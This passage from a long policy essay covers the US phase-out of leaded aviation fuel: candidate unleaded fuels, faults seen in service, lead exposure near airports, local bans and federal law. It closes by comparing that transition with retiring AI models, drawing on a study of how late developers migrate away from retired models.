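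100R is further from being a full replacement than those figures suggest. The FAA says the expanded approvals cover the same aircraft that could already use UL94, so most of the engines on the list did not need a 100-octane fuel. *The 100R Avgas Transition to Unleaded* (Herr, 2026), an article sponsored by Swift, says the approvals do not yet cover the high-compression 550-series engines or large radial engines. *Swift Plans Seven-Engine 100R Testing at FAA Technical Center* (Ryan, 2026) says Swift planned to test seven engines at the center, mainly high-compression models from Continental and Lycoming. Swift has also entered 100R for fleet authorization.

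Swift estimates that aircraft approved for 94-octane fuel burn 56 percent of the 100LL that certificated piston aircraft use. If that is right, aircraft that cannot use 94-octane fuel burn at most 44 percent, well below the 70 percent that trade groups usually quote. Swift benefits from a high estimate of its market, and groups defending 100LL from a low one.

Swift says that European Union and British regulators have accepted FAA approvals of 100R, according to Aviation Week's *Swift 100R Unleaded Avgas Approvals Grow In Europe*.

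**UL100**, also called UL100E, is a joint project of the chemical company LyondellBasell and the racing-fuel maker VP Racing. It was the first PAFI fuel to pass the initial knock tests and a 150-hour engine durability test, according to Plane & Pilot's *Another Unleaded Avgas Contender Goes Into Full-Scale Testing*. VP Racing reports that the full test programme, which began at the end of 2024, covers 12 engines, 9 aircraft and more than 214 materials. The test aircraft include a turbocharged Lancair and a Harvard, a wartime trainer with a radial engine.

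Those responsible for this schedule have given different finish dates for the tests, from September to the end of the year. In July 2026 the FAA expected to authorize the fuel in spring 2027. UL100 then had only a test-fuel specification, and its makers hoped to get a production specification in the autumn. Even with this authorization, the companies expect a small portion of the fleet to need changes to engines or operating procedures, according to AOPA's *Another 100-octane unleaded fuel advances*.

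### Faults in service

Unleaded fuels have raised concerns about damage to engines, seals, tanks and paint. Some of the reports involve fuels other than the 100-octane candidates, and investigators have found it hard to separate the effects of the fuel from those of the aircraft.

In October 2023 the University of North Dakota, which runs a large flight school, reported valve-seat recession in Lycoming engines that used unleaded UL94 fuel. Owners of old cars and tractors had worried about the same kind of wear when lead was removed from petrol. Lycoming investigated and said in April 2024 that UL94 may contribute to the wear under certain conditions. It found complicated interactions between the fuel's composition and the way it burns, but could not identify a single root cause. The result weakens the assumption that an engine needing only 94 octane can always do without lead, though it does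 not show how common the problem is.

In June 2024, the aircraft manufacturer Cirrus issued a service advisory about G100UL breaking down the sealant inside fuel tanks. Sealant can fail because of the fuel or because of poor surface preparation. GAMI and Cirrus have both investigated, but the FAA says the cause remains difficult to determine.

The reports of paint and O-ring damage came from a mechanic in California who tested G100UL and 100LL himself. AVweb, an aviation news site, published his findings in December 2024. G100UL appeared to damage paint in some circumstances, and new O-rings made of nitrile, a common synthetic rubber, swelled beyond their certified limits after five or six days in the fuel. One person's tests need repeating, and a loose ring can swell more freely than one held in a groove. But seals in a fuel system may touch fuel for years, so soaking them for a few days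 is not unreasonable.

GAMI recommends replacing nitrile parts with ones made of silicone or fluoropolymer. That may well solve the problem, but besides putting on a new label, an owner who switches has to find the affected parts and pay a mechanic to change them.

These reports do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many aircraft used each fuel, for how long, or how many had trouble. In March 2025, the FAA asked pilots and mechanics to report more of their experience with unleaded fuels. It also plans to soak the same materials in each candidate fuel and in 100LL, so that the results are comparable.

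Leaded fuel causes maintenance problems too, but owners tend to accept them because they are familiar. Papaefstathiou describes grey oil and fouled spark plugs in engines designed for unleaded petrol, and changes the oil twice as often because of the lead. The FAA expects engines to need oil changes and spark-plug maintenance less often on unleaded fuel. A fair comparison would include these problems and the harm from lead, along with the new fuels' faults and the number of engine failures each fuel causes.

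### Several fuels and one tank

All three candidates are approved, or are seeking approval, to be mixed with 100LL in an aircraft's tank, but none of their makers supports mixing one unleaded fuel with another. A pilot who takes off with G100UL and lands at an airport that sells only 100R therefore cannot simply top up, even if the aircraft is approved for both. The FAA does not yet know whether such mixtures are safe and plans to test fifty-fifty blends.

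Keeping the fuels apart is hard because refilling a tank leaves some of the old fuel in it. If a pilot refills whenever the tank is a quarter full, the old fuel makes up 25 percent of the mix after one refill, about 6 percent after two and about 1.6 percent after three. Unless tests show that small amounts are harmless, someone has to drain the tank to change fuels.

Airports with only one avgas tank have a similar problem on a larger scale. While the tank holds 100LL, the airport cannot supply unleaded fuel to customers who are ready to switch. If the airport replaces 100LL with 100R, visiting aircraft that are not approved for 100R cannot refuel. Some airports could use a fuel truck or trailer instead of paying for a second tank, but staff then have to make sure each aircraft gets the right fuel.

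If several fuels stay on the market and cannot be mixed, different regions may settle on different ones. A pilot planning a long flight would then have to check which fuel each stop sells, and choosing the wrong one could be dangerous. The FAA wants the market to choose the fuel or fuels that replace 100LL, and opposes requiring airports to buy extra tanks just for the transition. These aims could conflict. The agency concedes that incompatible fuels would require duplicate equipment unless the market converges on one fuel or a compatible set.

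Some remote Alaskan airports have one large tank and depend on infrequent deliveries, so they cannot safely empty it before changing fuels. They may have to blend a large amount of unleaded fuel into the remaining 100LL.

### From approval to sale

FAA approval makes it legal to use a fuel in an aircraft but does not require anyone to make, sell or insure it. In summer 2026, only 212 American airports offered any unleaded avgas, including the lower-octane grades.

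Many businesses want a consensus specification before they accept a new fuel. ASTM International develops these specifications through committees in which producers, distributors, manufacturers and users can examine the fuel's composition and test results. Aircraft and engine makers rely on these standards when they decide what their warranties cover, and airports use them to judge risk. GAMI's independent specification satisfied the FAA but did not go through this committee review. EAGLE, a joint programme of the FAA and industry groups to remove lead from avgas, reported that in June 2025 a California judge rejected an attempt to mandate sales of unleaded avgas, citing the lack of both industry consensus and an ASTM specification.

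Fear of lawsuits remains even when a fuel has a consensus standard. *Developing a High Octane Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (1997) described an industry besieged by numerous product-liability suits before Congress passed a law to limit them in 1994. An engine maker that approves a new fuel for a forty-year-old engine takes on a risk and earns little or nothing from it. Lycoming says it "generally does not support the STC process," as Papaefstathiou notes. The 2012 committee asked for a way to limit manufacturers' liability when they approve a new avgas, but the FAA still listed liability as an unresolved risk in 2026. Airport fuel sellers are exposed too, because most of their insurance policies cover the cost of the fuel but not the consequences of an accident.

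Fuel producers and buyers are waiting for each other to commit. Refiners may need more than two years to start large-scale production, and many want evidence that the industry accepts a fuel before they commit. Airports and pilots want a reliable supply at a known price before they accept it. The FAA says the price at full production is unknown, and so is the cost of modifying aircraft. Colorado has tried to help with grants to airports and tax credits to aircraft owners for the cost of certification.

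Pilots may keep buying leaded fuel even where an airport offers unleaded. *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport in San Diego sold more than a million gallons of leaded avgas in two years despite offering an unleaded alternative. Some of those customers may have needed higher octane or lacked approval to use the unleaded fuel, so it is unclear from sales alone how many could have switched.

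The FAA has also not defined how much unleaded fuel must be produced, how many airports must offer it, or what geographic area it must cover before aviation can do without 100LL (Ryan, 2026, *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others*). Without such a definition, people who want to keep 100LL can always argue that the alternatives are not available enough.

### Chemistry or institutions?

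Papaefstathiou blames institutions for the delay, arguing that the United States had a usable unleaded fuel in 1995 and another in 2022 but declined to adopt either. In this account, refiners kept a profitable product, engine makers avoided lawsuits, pilots' groups protected the existing supply, and successive governments left the problem to the next one. Papaefstathiou owns an engine designed for ordinary unleaded petrol and so has a personal stake in the argument, but several parts of it are convincing.

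For low-compression aircraft, institutions seem to have been the main obstacle. Hjelmco sold a suitable fuel in Sweden, where the government taxed it less than 100LL, and Lycoming approved it for many engines. American refiners and airports could have offered something similar in the 1990s. The valve wear in North Dakota is a reason to study such fuels more closely, but it became known in 2023 and cannot explain why so few airports sold them before then.

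Chemistry explains the long wait for a 100-octane unleaded fuel much better than weak incentives do. Hundreds of experimental blends did not produce a drop-in replacement, and even Sweden kept selling 100LL alongside its unleaded grade. The small market gave companies little reason to pay for the search, so better incentives might have sped it up, but they would not have removed the technical problem.

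Since 2022 the obstacles have been both technical and institutional. Reports about G100UL's effects on seals and sealants give airports and manufacturers legitimate reasons to hesitate over the fuel. But the FAA could have started comparing its effects on materials with those of 100LL soon after approving it, without waiting for the other candidates. The agency now expects to finish those tests in 2027. Liability and the lack of a consensus standard have also discouraged sales, and raising the fuel's octane would not solve either problem.

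Looking for one unleaded fuel for the whole fleet made sense for airports with one tank. It also meant that aircraft able to use a lower-octane unleaded fuel kept burning leaded fuel while researchers worked on the engines that were hardest to find a replacement for. AI providers have less reason to make everyone wait, because they can run an old and a new model side by side and withdraw the old one first from customers who can switch.

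## What did the wait cost, and can sales be stopped before every aircraft is ready?

American piston aircraft burn up to about 380 tonnes of lead a year, some of it close to homes and schools. In 2021 one California county decided not to wait for an unleaded fuel that every aircraft could use, and stopped sales of leaded fuel at its airports. The FAA objected, and in 2024 Congress barred most other airports from doing the same before the end of 2030 unless they have a suitable replacement.

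### Lead in the air around airports

EPA's *Finding That Lead Emissions From Aircraft Engines That Operate on Leaded Fuel* (2023) concluded that lead in the air may reasonably be expected to endanger public health, and that engines burning leaded avgas contribute to that lead. The contribution was easy to show because piston aircraft emitted about 470 US tons of lead in 2017, 70 percent of the lead that entered the country's air that year. The evidence of danger comes from decades of research, mostly on other sources of lead, in which scientists found no level of lead that is safe for children's thinking. The finding therefore depends very little on studies of children near airports.

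Lead levels fall steeply with distance from the aircraft. Before takeoff, pilots of piston aircraft stop near the end of the runway and run up the engine to test it, so the exhaust collects in one place. State and local agencies measured the air at 17 airports for at least a year, mostly in 2012 and 2013. The federal limit is 0.15 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, averaged over three months. Two California airports with monitors close to the run-up area exceeded the limit. San Carlos reached 0.33 and McClellan-Palomar reached 0.17. Reid-Hillview, a busy airport for small aircraft in San Jose, reached 0.10.

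The EPA then modelled lead levels at 13,000 airports. It estimated that lead falls below the federal limit within 50 metres of the most polluted spot, but stays above the background level for at least 500 metres at busier airports. About 5.2 million Americans live within 500 metres of a runway, including 363,000 children aged five or under. Many of these people live beside quiet airstrips, and the EPA does not assume that they all breathe in lead from aircraft.

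### Lead in children's blood

Researchers have looked for an effect of leaded aviation fuel on children in three states. *A Geospatial Analysis of the Effects of Aviation Gasoline on Childhood Blood Lead Levels* (Miranda, Anthopolos and Hastings, 2011) compared children's blood tests from six counties in North Carolina, adjusting for the age of housing, family circumstances and the season. Children who lived within 500 metres of an airport had more lead in their blood. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*, a review, reports that the sample included 125,197 children and that the effect extended to 1.5 kilometres.

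The economist Sammy Zahran led a larger study in Michigan, covering more than a million children and 448 airports, which the epidemiologist Lanphear (2022) summarized for Congress. Children within 1 kilometre of an airport were 25.2 percent more likely than those more than 4 kilometres away to have over 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood. The difference shrank to 16.5 percent between 1 and 2 kilometres, and to 9.1 percent between 2 and 3. Lead levels also fell in the months after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when small aircraft flew less.

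Santa Clara County, which owns Reid-Hillview, then approved a $250,000 contract with Zahran's research group, according to the County of Santa Clara's *Airport lead* page. Zahran, Keyes and Lanphear (2023) published the journal version of the results as *Leaded aviation gasoline exposure risk and child blood lead levels*. They analysed 14,804 blood samples taken from 2011 to 2020 from children aged five or under who lived within a mile and a half of the airport. The average blood lead level was 1.8 micrograms per decilitre. They compared children by distance from the airport, wind direction and the amount of piston-engine traffic in the 60 days before each test, because about half the lead in blood clears in a month.

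| Comparison | Difference in blood lead (micrograms per decilitre) |
|---|---|
| Within half a mile of the airport, against half a mile to a mile away | 0.23 higher |
| East of the airport (mostly downwind), against north | 0.24 higher |
| Heaviest traffic against lightest, all children | 0.17 higher |
| Heaviest traffic against lightest, children within half a mile | 0.92 higher |
| Heaviest traffic against lightest, one-year-olds near the airport | 1.60 higher |
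| February to July 2020, when the pandemic cut traffic by 34 to 44 percent, against other times | 0.10 to 0.24 lower, depending on the adjustments |

A difference of 0.2 is roughly half the rise that researchers found in Flint, Michigan, after a change of water supply put lead in the city's tap water. It is about a ninth of the local average. Only 1.5 percent of the children reached 4.5 micrograms, the level at which California's health department acts. The average effect on one child is too small for a parent or doctor to notice, but it matters because it affects many children and there is no known safe level of lead.

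In a response to the EPA, McDonald (2022) argued that the lead could have come from other sources. Growers once used a lead pesticide in orchards around the airport, and vehicles burned leaded petrol at a neighbouring speedway and on two main roads. The study also counted only homes built before 1960 as likely to have lead paint, although California law presumes it may be present in any home built before 1978.

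These are good reasons to doubt a simple comparison of one street with another, but they do much less to explain why children near the airport had more lead in their blood after two busy months than after two quiet ones. Old paint and soil do not change with the flight schedule. Zahran and colleagues also compared children within the same census block, which removes much of the effect of soil that neighbours share. They found that distance from the old speedway made no detectable difference.

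The study has other weaknesses. Only 930 samples came from children within half a mile of the airport, so the large effects of air traffic on that group are uncertain. The pandemic changed how many aircraft flew, but it also changed where children spent their time and perhaps which children had blood tests. The fall in blood lead during those months also became statistically weak after all the adjustments.

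The county also had an interest in the result, because its board wanted to close the airport. According to San José Spotlight's *Blood lead levels near San Jose airport are average, despite alarm*, the county brought in Lanphear to review the original report. Lanphear later became a co-author of the journal version. Another reviewer, Mark Cullen, called the work "technically very well done" in comments included in Mountain Data Group's *Response to External Reviews of Leaded Aviation Gasoline Exposure Risk* (2021).

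Another objection, from the newspaper's headline, is that children near the airport have ordinary lead levels. The newspaper's own figures fit this poorly, since it reports a local average of 1.83 micrograms and a national average, for a younger age group, of 1 to 1.3. But even a child with an average amount of lead in the blood could have less without the aircraft, so a comparison with the national average would not settle the matter.

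Together, studies in three states make it very likely that avgas adds lead to the blood of children who live near busy airports, though Zahran led two of the studies. The size of the effect is much less certain.

### Tonnes and dollars

The fuel specification gives an upper bound on the lead that American aircraft burn in a year. The limit for 100LL is 0.56 grams per litre, or 2.12 grams per US gallon, and a gallon is 3.785 litres:

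180,000,000 gallons × 3.785 litres × 0.56 grams ≈ 382,000,000 grams, or 382 tonnes

The true figure may be lower, because refiners can meet the specification with half as much lead. The EPA's figure for 2017 is 470 US tons (about 426 tonnes), which implies that aircraft burned more fuel then. About 95 percent of the lead leaves in the exhaust.

Aircraft have burned fuel containing up to about 1,600 tonnes of lead since September 2022, when the FAA first approved an unleaded fuel for nearly every piston aeroplane. Only part of that was avoidable, because the unleaded fuel's maker could not have supplied the whole country immediately. The EPA estimates that civil aircraft have put about 113,000 US tons of lead into American air since 1930.

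Wolfe, Giang and colleagues (2016), in *Costs of IQ Loss from Leaded Aviation Gasoline Emissions*, estimated that lead from aircraft reduces lifetime earnings by $1.06 billion a year in 2006 dollars. The possible range was $0.01 billion to $11.6 billion, with a median of $0.60 billion. They modelled how the lead spreads through the air, then used earlier research to convert air lead into blood lead, blood lead into lost IQ points, and lost IQ points into lower earnings. Counting the wider effects on the economy raised the $1.06 billion estimate by 54 percent.

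Expressed per gallon, this cost can be compared with fuel prices. The EPA estimated that aircraft emitted 560 US tons of lead in 2008, the year the model represents. The central estimate is therefore about $2 per gram of lead, or $4 per gallon of 100LL. The median is a little over $2 a gallon, and the bottom of the range is about 4 cents. In 2024, unleaded 94-octane fuel cost on average 68 cents a gallon more than 100LL, so for aircraft that can use it, switching looks worthwhile on either the central or the median estimate.

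These figures leave out harm to adults. *Cardiovascular Mortality and Leaded Aviation Fuel* examined deaths among people aged 65 and over in North Carolina. Death rates near airports with one runway were higher in years with more piston aircraft traffic, but death rates near airports with several runways were not. *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality*, a study of car racing, estimated the damage at more than $1,100 for every gram of lead added to the fuel. At that rate, avgas would cause over $400 billion of damage a year, which is hard to believe. Racing cars burn their fuel at ground level near crowds, while aircraft release about half their lead in flight, away from airports. The racing study is therefore better evidence that leaded fuel kills some older people than of how many die because of aircraft.

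### Who bears the harm and who benefits

Most of the benefit goes to people who fly for their own purposes. By the EPA's count, personal and recreational trips made up 67 percent of general aviation hours in 2019, business trips 12 percent, flying lessons 8 percent and medical flights less than 1 percent. These shares include some turbine aircraft, which don't burn leaded fuel. Crop-dusting and supply flights to remote places matter far more to the people who rely on them than their share of hours suggests, but the need for those flights is a weak argument for using leaded fuel in recreational aircraft that could use something else.

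The children who breathe the exhaust benefit little from the flights. In Michigan, children near airports were more likely to live in households that received public assistance. The EPA compared people within 1 kilometre of the runway with people 1 to 5 kilometres away at 2,022 airports. The nearer group had a larger share of people on low incomes at 761 airports and a larger share of people of colour at 666, so both patterns are common but neither holds at most airports.

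Pilots drain a little fuel before a flight to check it for water and dirt, and some pour this leaded fuel onto the ground. In a survey of 146 pilots, 36 percent said they did this with every sample. They could stop without a new fuel or FAA approval.

The FAA (2023) advised airports to move run-up areas farther from homes while they wait for an unleaded fuel. This is also cheap, and it targets the places where the air is worst. But run-ups produce only about 11 percent of the lead emitted at airports, according to research that Zahran and colleagues cite.

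### What happened when Santa Clara County stopped selling it

In August 2021, soon after the study came out, the county's board voted to end leaded sales at Reid-Hillview and at its smaller airport, San Martin. The County of Santa Clara had announced that children within half a mile of Reid-Hillview had 20 percent more lead in their blood than those a little farther away. Leaded sales ended on January 1, 2022. Both airports could offer unleaded 94-octane fuel, which suited many training aircraft, but owners of high-compression aircraft had to buy fuel elsewhere.

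Pilots' groups and the FAA objected on safety grounds. A pilot or fuel-truck driver might put 94-octane fuel into an engine that needs 100, and knock could destroy the engine just after takeoff. Pilots who could not refuel at their home airport might also try to stretch their remaining fuel, or make an extra flight just to fill up.

These dangers are real, but the number of incidents after the ban would not be enough to measure them, because pilots who use airports that sell every grade also run out of fuel. A better measure would be how much more often aircraft that used the two airports ran out of fuel after 2021 than before. A county can reduce misfuelling with clear labels and by checking each aircraft's approval before filling it, but it can do less about a pilot who takes off with too little fuel.

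The legal dispute was over the conditions of federal grants that the county had already accepted. These conditions, called grant assurances, include serving all kinds of aircraft on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. The FAA investigated whether the county had broken them by banning the only fuel that some aircraft could use. The county argued that it was protecting residents' health. Reid-Hillview's grant conditions run until 2031, and the same board that ended leaded sales was trying to close the airport before then, so pilots could easily see the fuel ban as a step towards closure.

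The ban stopped sales of leaded fuel at the two airports, but aircraft could still burn it there. A visitor who filled up in another county emitted as much lead over San Jose as before. Estimates based on the leaded fuel the airport no longer sold therefore overstate how much lead the neighbourhood was spared. The ban probably reduced lead most from aircraft based at the airport that could use the 94-octane fuel and flew short training circuits. In late 2024 Reid-Hillview also began to sell the 100-octane G100UL. Until then, the county had gone nearly three years without fuel for aircraft that needed more than 94 octane.

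### What happened when San Diego only offered an alternative

Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport, owned by the city of San Diego, added an unleaded 94-octane fuel in November 2024 but kept selling leaded 100LL. Walsh reports, from an investigation by the newsroom inewsource, that in two years the airport sold just over 24 gallons of the unleaded fuel and over a million gallons of the leaded, more than any other general aviation airport in the country. Its leaded sales in 2025 were the highest in more than a decade.

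The limits of 94-octane fuel cannot explain sales of only 24 gallons, which would not fill the tanks of one small training aircraft. Even the pilots' association that gave the most pessimistic estimate accepted that aircraft able to use lower-octane fuel burn about 30 percent of all avgas. If San Diego's customers were typical, they could have bought well over 100,000 gallons of unleaded fuel after it went on sale.

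Some owners had not obtained the approval they needed, and others may have worried about the valve wear reported by a North Dakota flight school. One reader of Walsh's article suspected that the seller had priced the fuel so that nobody would buy it. Whatever the reason, a pilot who chooses 100LL saves money or trouble but exposes other people to lead. More than 30 schools lie under the flight paths or within two miles of them, and the county has not tested children near the airport specifically.

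Owners need an unleaded pump before they can switch, but the San Diego figures suggest that a pump alone may achieve almost nothing. The city could have made unleaded fuel cheaper than 100LL, paid for approvals, or given flight schools a deadline for switching. Each would have put some pressure on people who could switch while leaving 100LL on sale for those who could not.

### What Congress protected

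The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 settled the question Santa Clara County had raised, at least for a few years. An airport that takes federal grants, and where 100LL was available at any time in 2022, may not prohibit or restrict its sale. This rule ends on December 31, 2030 (the end of 2032 in Alaska), or earlier if the airport has a qualifying unleaded fuel on sale. The FAA must have authorized that fuel for nearly all piston aircraft and engines, and the fuel must meet an industry consensus standard or another standard the FAA accepts. An airport that breaks the rule faces a penalty of $5,000 a day.

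The reference to 2022 may exclude Reid-Hillview and San Martin, which stopped selling leaded fuel on January 1 of that year. The older grant conditions still apply to both airports.

Whether any fuel already qualifies depends largely on the FAA. G100UL is approved for nearly all piston aeroplanes and for the Robinson R22 and R44 helicopters, but it has no consensus standard. The agency could accept the maker's own specification instead, as it did when it approved the fuel for use in aircraft. But the agency says it will enforce the grant conditions until unleaded alternatives for the whole fleet are "widely and locally accessible" (FAA, 2026). That sounds stricter than the act, under which an airport needs a suitable fuel only on its own field.

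Congress had a good reason to act. If hundreds of airports had dropped 100LL at different times, a pilot of a high-compression aircraft could have landed after a long flight and found no usable fuel. A national rule also prevents a local council that dislikes its airport from restricting fuel to shut it down.

But the rule protects far more people than this reason requires, including the weekend flyer in San Diego who can switch. An airport with two tanks could protect owners who cannot switch by selling 100LL only to aircraft that have no approved alternative, and unleaded fuel to everyone else. The act seems to rule this out, because it forbids restrictions on sales as well as bans.

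### Why 2030 is not yet an end date

Under the act, the FAA must also help the industry eliminate leaded avgas safely by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. This is a goal for the agency and does not make the fuel illegal after that date. When the airports' duty to sell 100LL expires, they will be free to stop or continue selling it.

In its July 2026 transition plan, the FAA divides the work into four phases.

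| Phase | Main work | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorization and comparison | Finish approving the three candidate fuels and test them side by side | Until late 2027 |
| 2. Market experience | Increase production, start phasing out 100LL, send the first unleaded fuel to Alaska | Not yet set |
| 3. National transition | Convert aircraft and airports in every state except Alaska | Complete by the end of 2030 |
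| 4. Alaska | Convert the Alaskan fleet and distribute unleaded fuel across the state | Complete by the end of 2032 |

The agency will publish a second version of the plan in late 2027, with a schedule for the last three phases. It says it cannot write a complete plan until it knows which fuels will be available, what they will cost aircraft owners and whether pilots can mix them. This leaves about three years for the second and third phases together. Refiners alone may need more than two of those years to start large-scale production. Any delay in the tests would shorten the time for converting aircraft by the same amount.

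The FAA also accepts that ending 100LL will take federal rules. The 2023 endangerment finding started that process, but it "does not ban or impose restrictions on" leaded fuel (EPA, 2023). According to EPA's *Regulations for Lead Emissions from Aircraft*, EPA now has a duty to propose and issue emission standards for the engines, and the FAA has a duty to set standards for the fuel. The FAA promised in October 2023 to begin writing its rule. Almost three years later, it still listed aligning its timetable with the regulatory requirements among the problems to solve in the first phase.

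Without a rule, 100LL will end only if refiners, distributors and airports choose to give up a product that sells, and the San Diego figures give little reason to expect that. A rule with a firm date would also assure makers of unleaded fuel that they will have customers. But regulators do not want to set a date until the fuel is available in quantity, and investors may not fund that much production without one. With car petrol, the EPA could set falling lead limits in advance because refiners already knew how to make unleaded petrol.

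### Why Alaska gets longer

Most Alaskan communities have no road to the rest of the state. Small aircraft bring mail, food and medicine and carry patients to hospital, so a village with no usable avgas could lose those services. Many places receive fuel by barge during the few ice-free months. An airport that misses a delivery, or receives a fuel its aircraft cannot use, may wait most of a year for another. Airports with a single tank may also have to blend the new fuel into the old.

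These are strong reasons for more time, and the FAA plans to use that time. The first shipments of unleaded fuel should reach Alaska during the second phase, years before the state has to finish the change.

The extension also leaves lead in the air for longer around people who live close to runways. Alaska Natives make up 15 percent of the state's population but 48 percent of those living within 500 metres of a runway, or about 16,000 people. Many of them depend on the aircraft whose exhaust they breathe. They have a better claim to decide how to balance air service against lead exposure than pilots elsewhere, who benefit from leaded fuel while it harms other people's children.

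Congress gave the extension to all of Alaska, including Anchorage, which has a port, roads and a busy general aviation airport, Merrill Field. Monitors there measured 0.07 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, about the same as at Gillespie Field near San Diego. Limiting the extension to airports without road access would have matched the reason for it more closely. Similarly, an AI provider could give extra time to named customers instead of to everyone in a region.

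### States, Europe and the last supplier

California's Senate Bill 1193, signed in September 2024, bans sales of leaded avgas in the state from January 1, 2031, the day after the federal protection ends. The legislature dropped earlier dates it had considered for some airports. California's aircraft emit more lead than any other state's, about 50 US tons in 2017, so the law gives fuel producers a large market with a known starting date. The ban comes too late to help Californians who are toddlers in 2026, and it could cause trouble for pilots if no suitable fuel is ready. Congress could also extend the federal protection, which would put the two laws in conflict.

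Colorado has relied more on grants to airports and tax credits for aircraft owners. These reduce the cost of switching, but owners can still choose not to switch. A state could sensibly combine these incentives with California's approach, which is more certain to end sales but less likely to have aircraft ready beforehand.

The European Union has restricted the additive rather than the fuel, by placing TEL on the list of substances that companies may use only with authorization. Since May 1, 2025, a company has needed a permit, or a pending application filed on time, to blend TEL into avgas in the EU. Applicants have to show that the benefits outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists, and each permit has a review date. The burden of proof therefore falls on the company that wants to keep using lead, whereas in the United States it falls on an airport that wants to stop selling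 leaded fuel.

The European rule has a large gap, however, because it covers blending leaded fuel but not burning it, and distributors can still import finished 100LL. Pilots may pay more and have fewer suppliers while emitting just as much lead per flight.

Leaded avgas could also end without any government deciding to end it. One company, Innospec, supplies TEL to the American market from a plant at Ellesmere Port in England. The FAA says Innospec has indicated that it will eventually stop production, and that the only other potential sources could leave the United States dependent on countries such as China. A fire, a bankruptcy or a new British regulation could stop production with less warning, leaving refiners and airports with only their existing stocks.

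That possibility weakens the argument that waiting is the safe choice for pilots. An owner with a high-compression engine is better off with a planned end to 100LL, even an inconvenient one, than with a sudden end before any replacement is on sale nearby. Airports can prepare for either outcome by moving aircraft to unleaded fuel now if they can use it, which would leave more of a shrinking supply of 100LL for those that cannot.

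## Who depends on an old AI model, and what stops them moving?

Developers can move most software that uses a hosted AI model to a newer version with a few lines of new code, but they tend to do so only after the old version has shut down. Moving is harder for some users, such as companies that have fine-tuned a version or must test every replacement for months.

### Most developers move late

The broadest evidence comes from *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of public code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects. Programmers save changes there as commits, each with a short message describing the change. Kim searched these messages for names of retired models alongside words such as "migrate" and "deprecated", and found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects, made between 2024 and September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI,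 Anthropic and Google. For 3,933 of these, the model had shut down by the time of the study, so Kim could check whether the change came before or after the shutdown.

Because automatic matching makes mistakes, two researchers separately labelled a sample of 300 matched commits. They agreed closely on most questions and judged only 62 percent of the commits to be real migrations. Many of the others just updated a list of available models. False matches were more common before shutdown dates than after. Kim's correction for this raised the estimated share of migrations that came after shutdown from 72 to 82 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 79 to 84.

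The median change came 39 days after shutdown. Only 27 percent of the late changes came within a month, and 55 percent within three months. Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. Experience didn't seem to help much either. In 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73 percent of changes were late both the first time and afterwards, though the median delay fell from 45 days to 22.

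A late migration does not always mean that a program had failed, because the program may have had no active users or may have stopped using the old model earlier. The two researchers classed 40 percent of the real late migrations as repairs, 45 percent as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14 percent as tidying up. So roughly a third of all migrations repaired something that had already broken, which is still a lot but far less than 82 percent.

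Most of these changes were small. In 94 percent of migrations, developers had to edit the program itself because they had written the model's name into the code instead of a separate settings file. The amount of work depended on what the application did.

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) | Made after shutdown (uncorrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
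| Sends prompts and uses the replies | 78% | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Searches stored documents for the model | 8% | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 | 65% |

The figure of 693 lines comes from only 62 migrations. In the sample the researchers checked by hand, the three more complex types needed between 224 and 411 lines. Lines of code also don't measure the time developers spend testing, which may be most of the work.

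Many developers were late to switch models even when switching was easy. Applications that needed six new lines of code were late at least as often as those that needed hundreds. A few projects already had a software layer that made it easy to change models, and 70 percent of their changes were late. Most of these developers resemble pilots who keep buying 100LL out of habit. A provider that kept an unsafe model running until everyone had left would mostly be waiting for people who could have moved in an afternoon.

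In about 8 percent of the real migrations, the program had failed without anyone noticing because it hid the error, for example by showing an apology or returning an empty result. One program for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. Suddenly retiring a model can therefore cause its own harm if people keep relying on answers from programs that used it.

### Would a longer notice period help?

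Kim estimates that 89 percent of migrations away from Anthropic's models came after shutdown. Anthropic had given 60 to 114 days' notice. OpenAI gave a year's notice before it closed the Assistants API, an interface for building chat assistants, and 13 percent of migrations away from it came after shutdown.

To estimate the effect of notice, Kim fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of a late migration to the logarithm of the notice period. The odds are the late share divided by the share on time. With the coefficient of −1.36 that Kim obtained after correcting for false matches, the formula is:

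new odds = old odds × (new notice ÷ old notice)^(−1.36)

If 89 percent of migrations are late with 60 days' notice, about 64 percent would still be late with 180 days' notice and about 41 percent with a full year's. These estimates come from multiplying the original odds of being late, about 8.1 to 1, by 0.22 for 180 days and by 0.086 for a year.

The prediction for a year is far above the 13 percent that Kim observed for the Assistants API. One likely reason is that the retirements differed in other ways that also affected how quickly people moved. Developers leaving the Assistants API had to rewrite part of their program rather than just change a model name, which Kim suggests may have encouraged them to plan. When OpenAI released the successor in March 2025, it also announced that it intended to close the Assistants API, so attentive developers had about 17 months' notice. Nearly all the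 short notices came from Anthropic and the long ones from OpenAI, so the regression cannot fully separate the effect of notice from differences between the two companies' customers.

Retirements with similar notice periods had very different results. OpenAI gave 183 days' notice for gpt-4-vision-preview, and 97 percent of migrations were late. It gave 181 days for gpt-4-turbo-preview, and 59 percent were late. Six months' notice is not enough by itself to make most developers move on time.

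The 13 percent figure is also probably too low, because Kim collected the data about a month after the Assistants API closed. If 27 percent of its late migrations had happened by then, as in the study as a whole, the eventual late share would be about 36 percent. That is close to the regression's prediction, so confounding may explain less of the gap than it seemed to. The prediction is also uncertain, because the coefficient weakened to −0.95 when Kim added Google's retirements using assumed notice periods. That coefficient implies that 59 percent would be late even with a year's notice. Longer notice probably helps, but how much it helps is unclear from these data.

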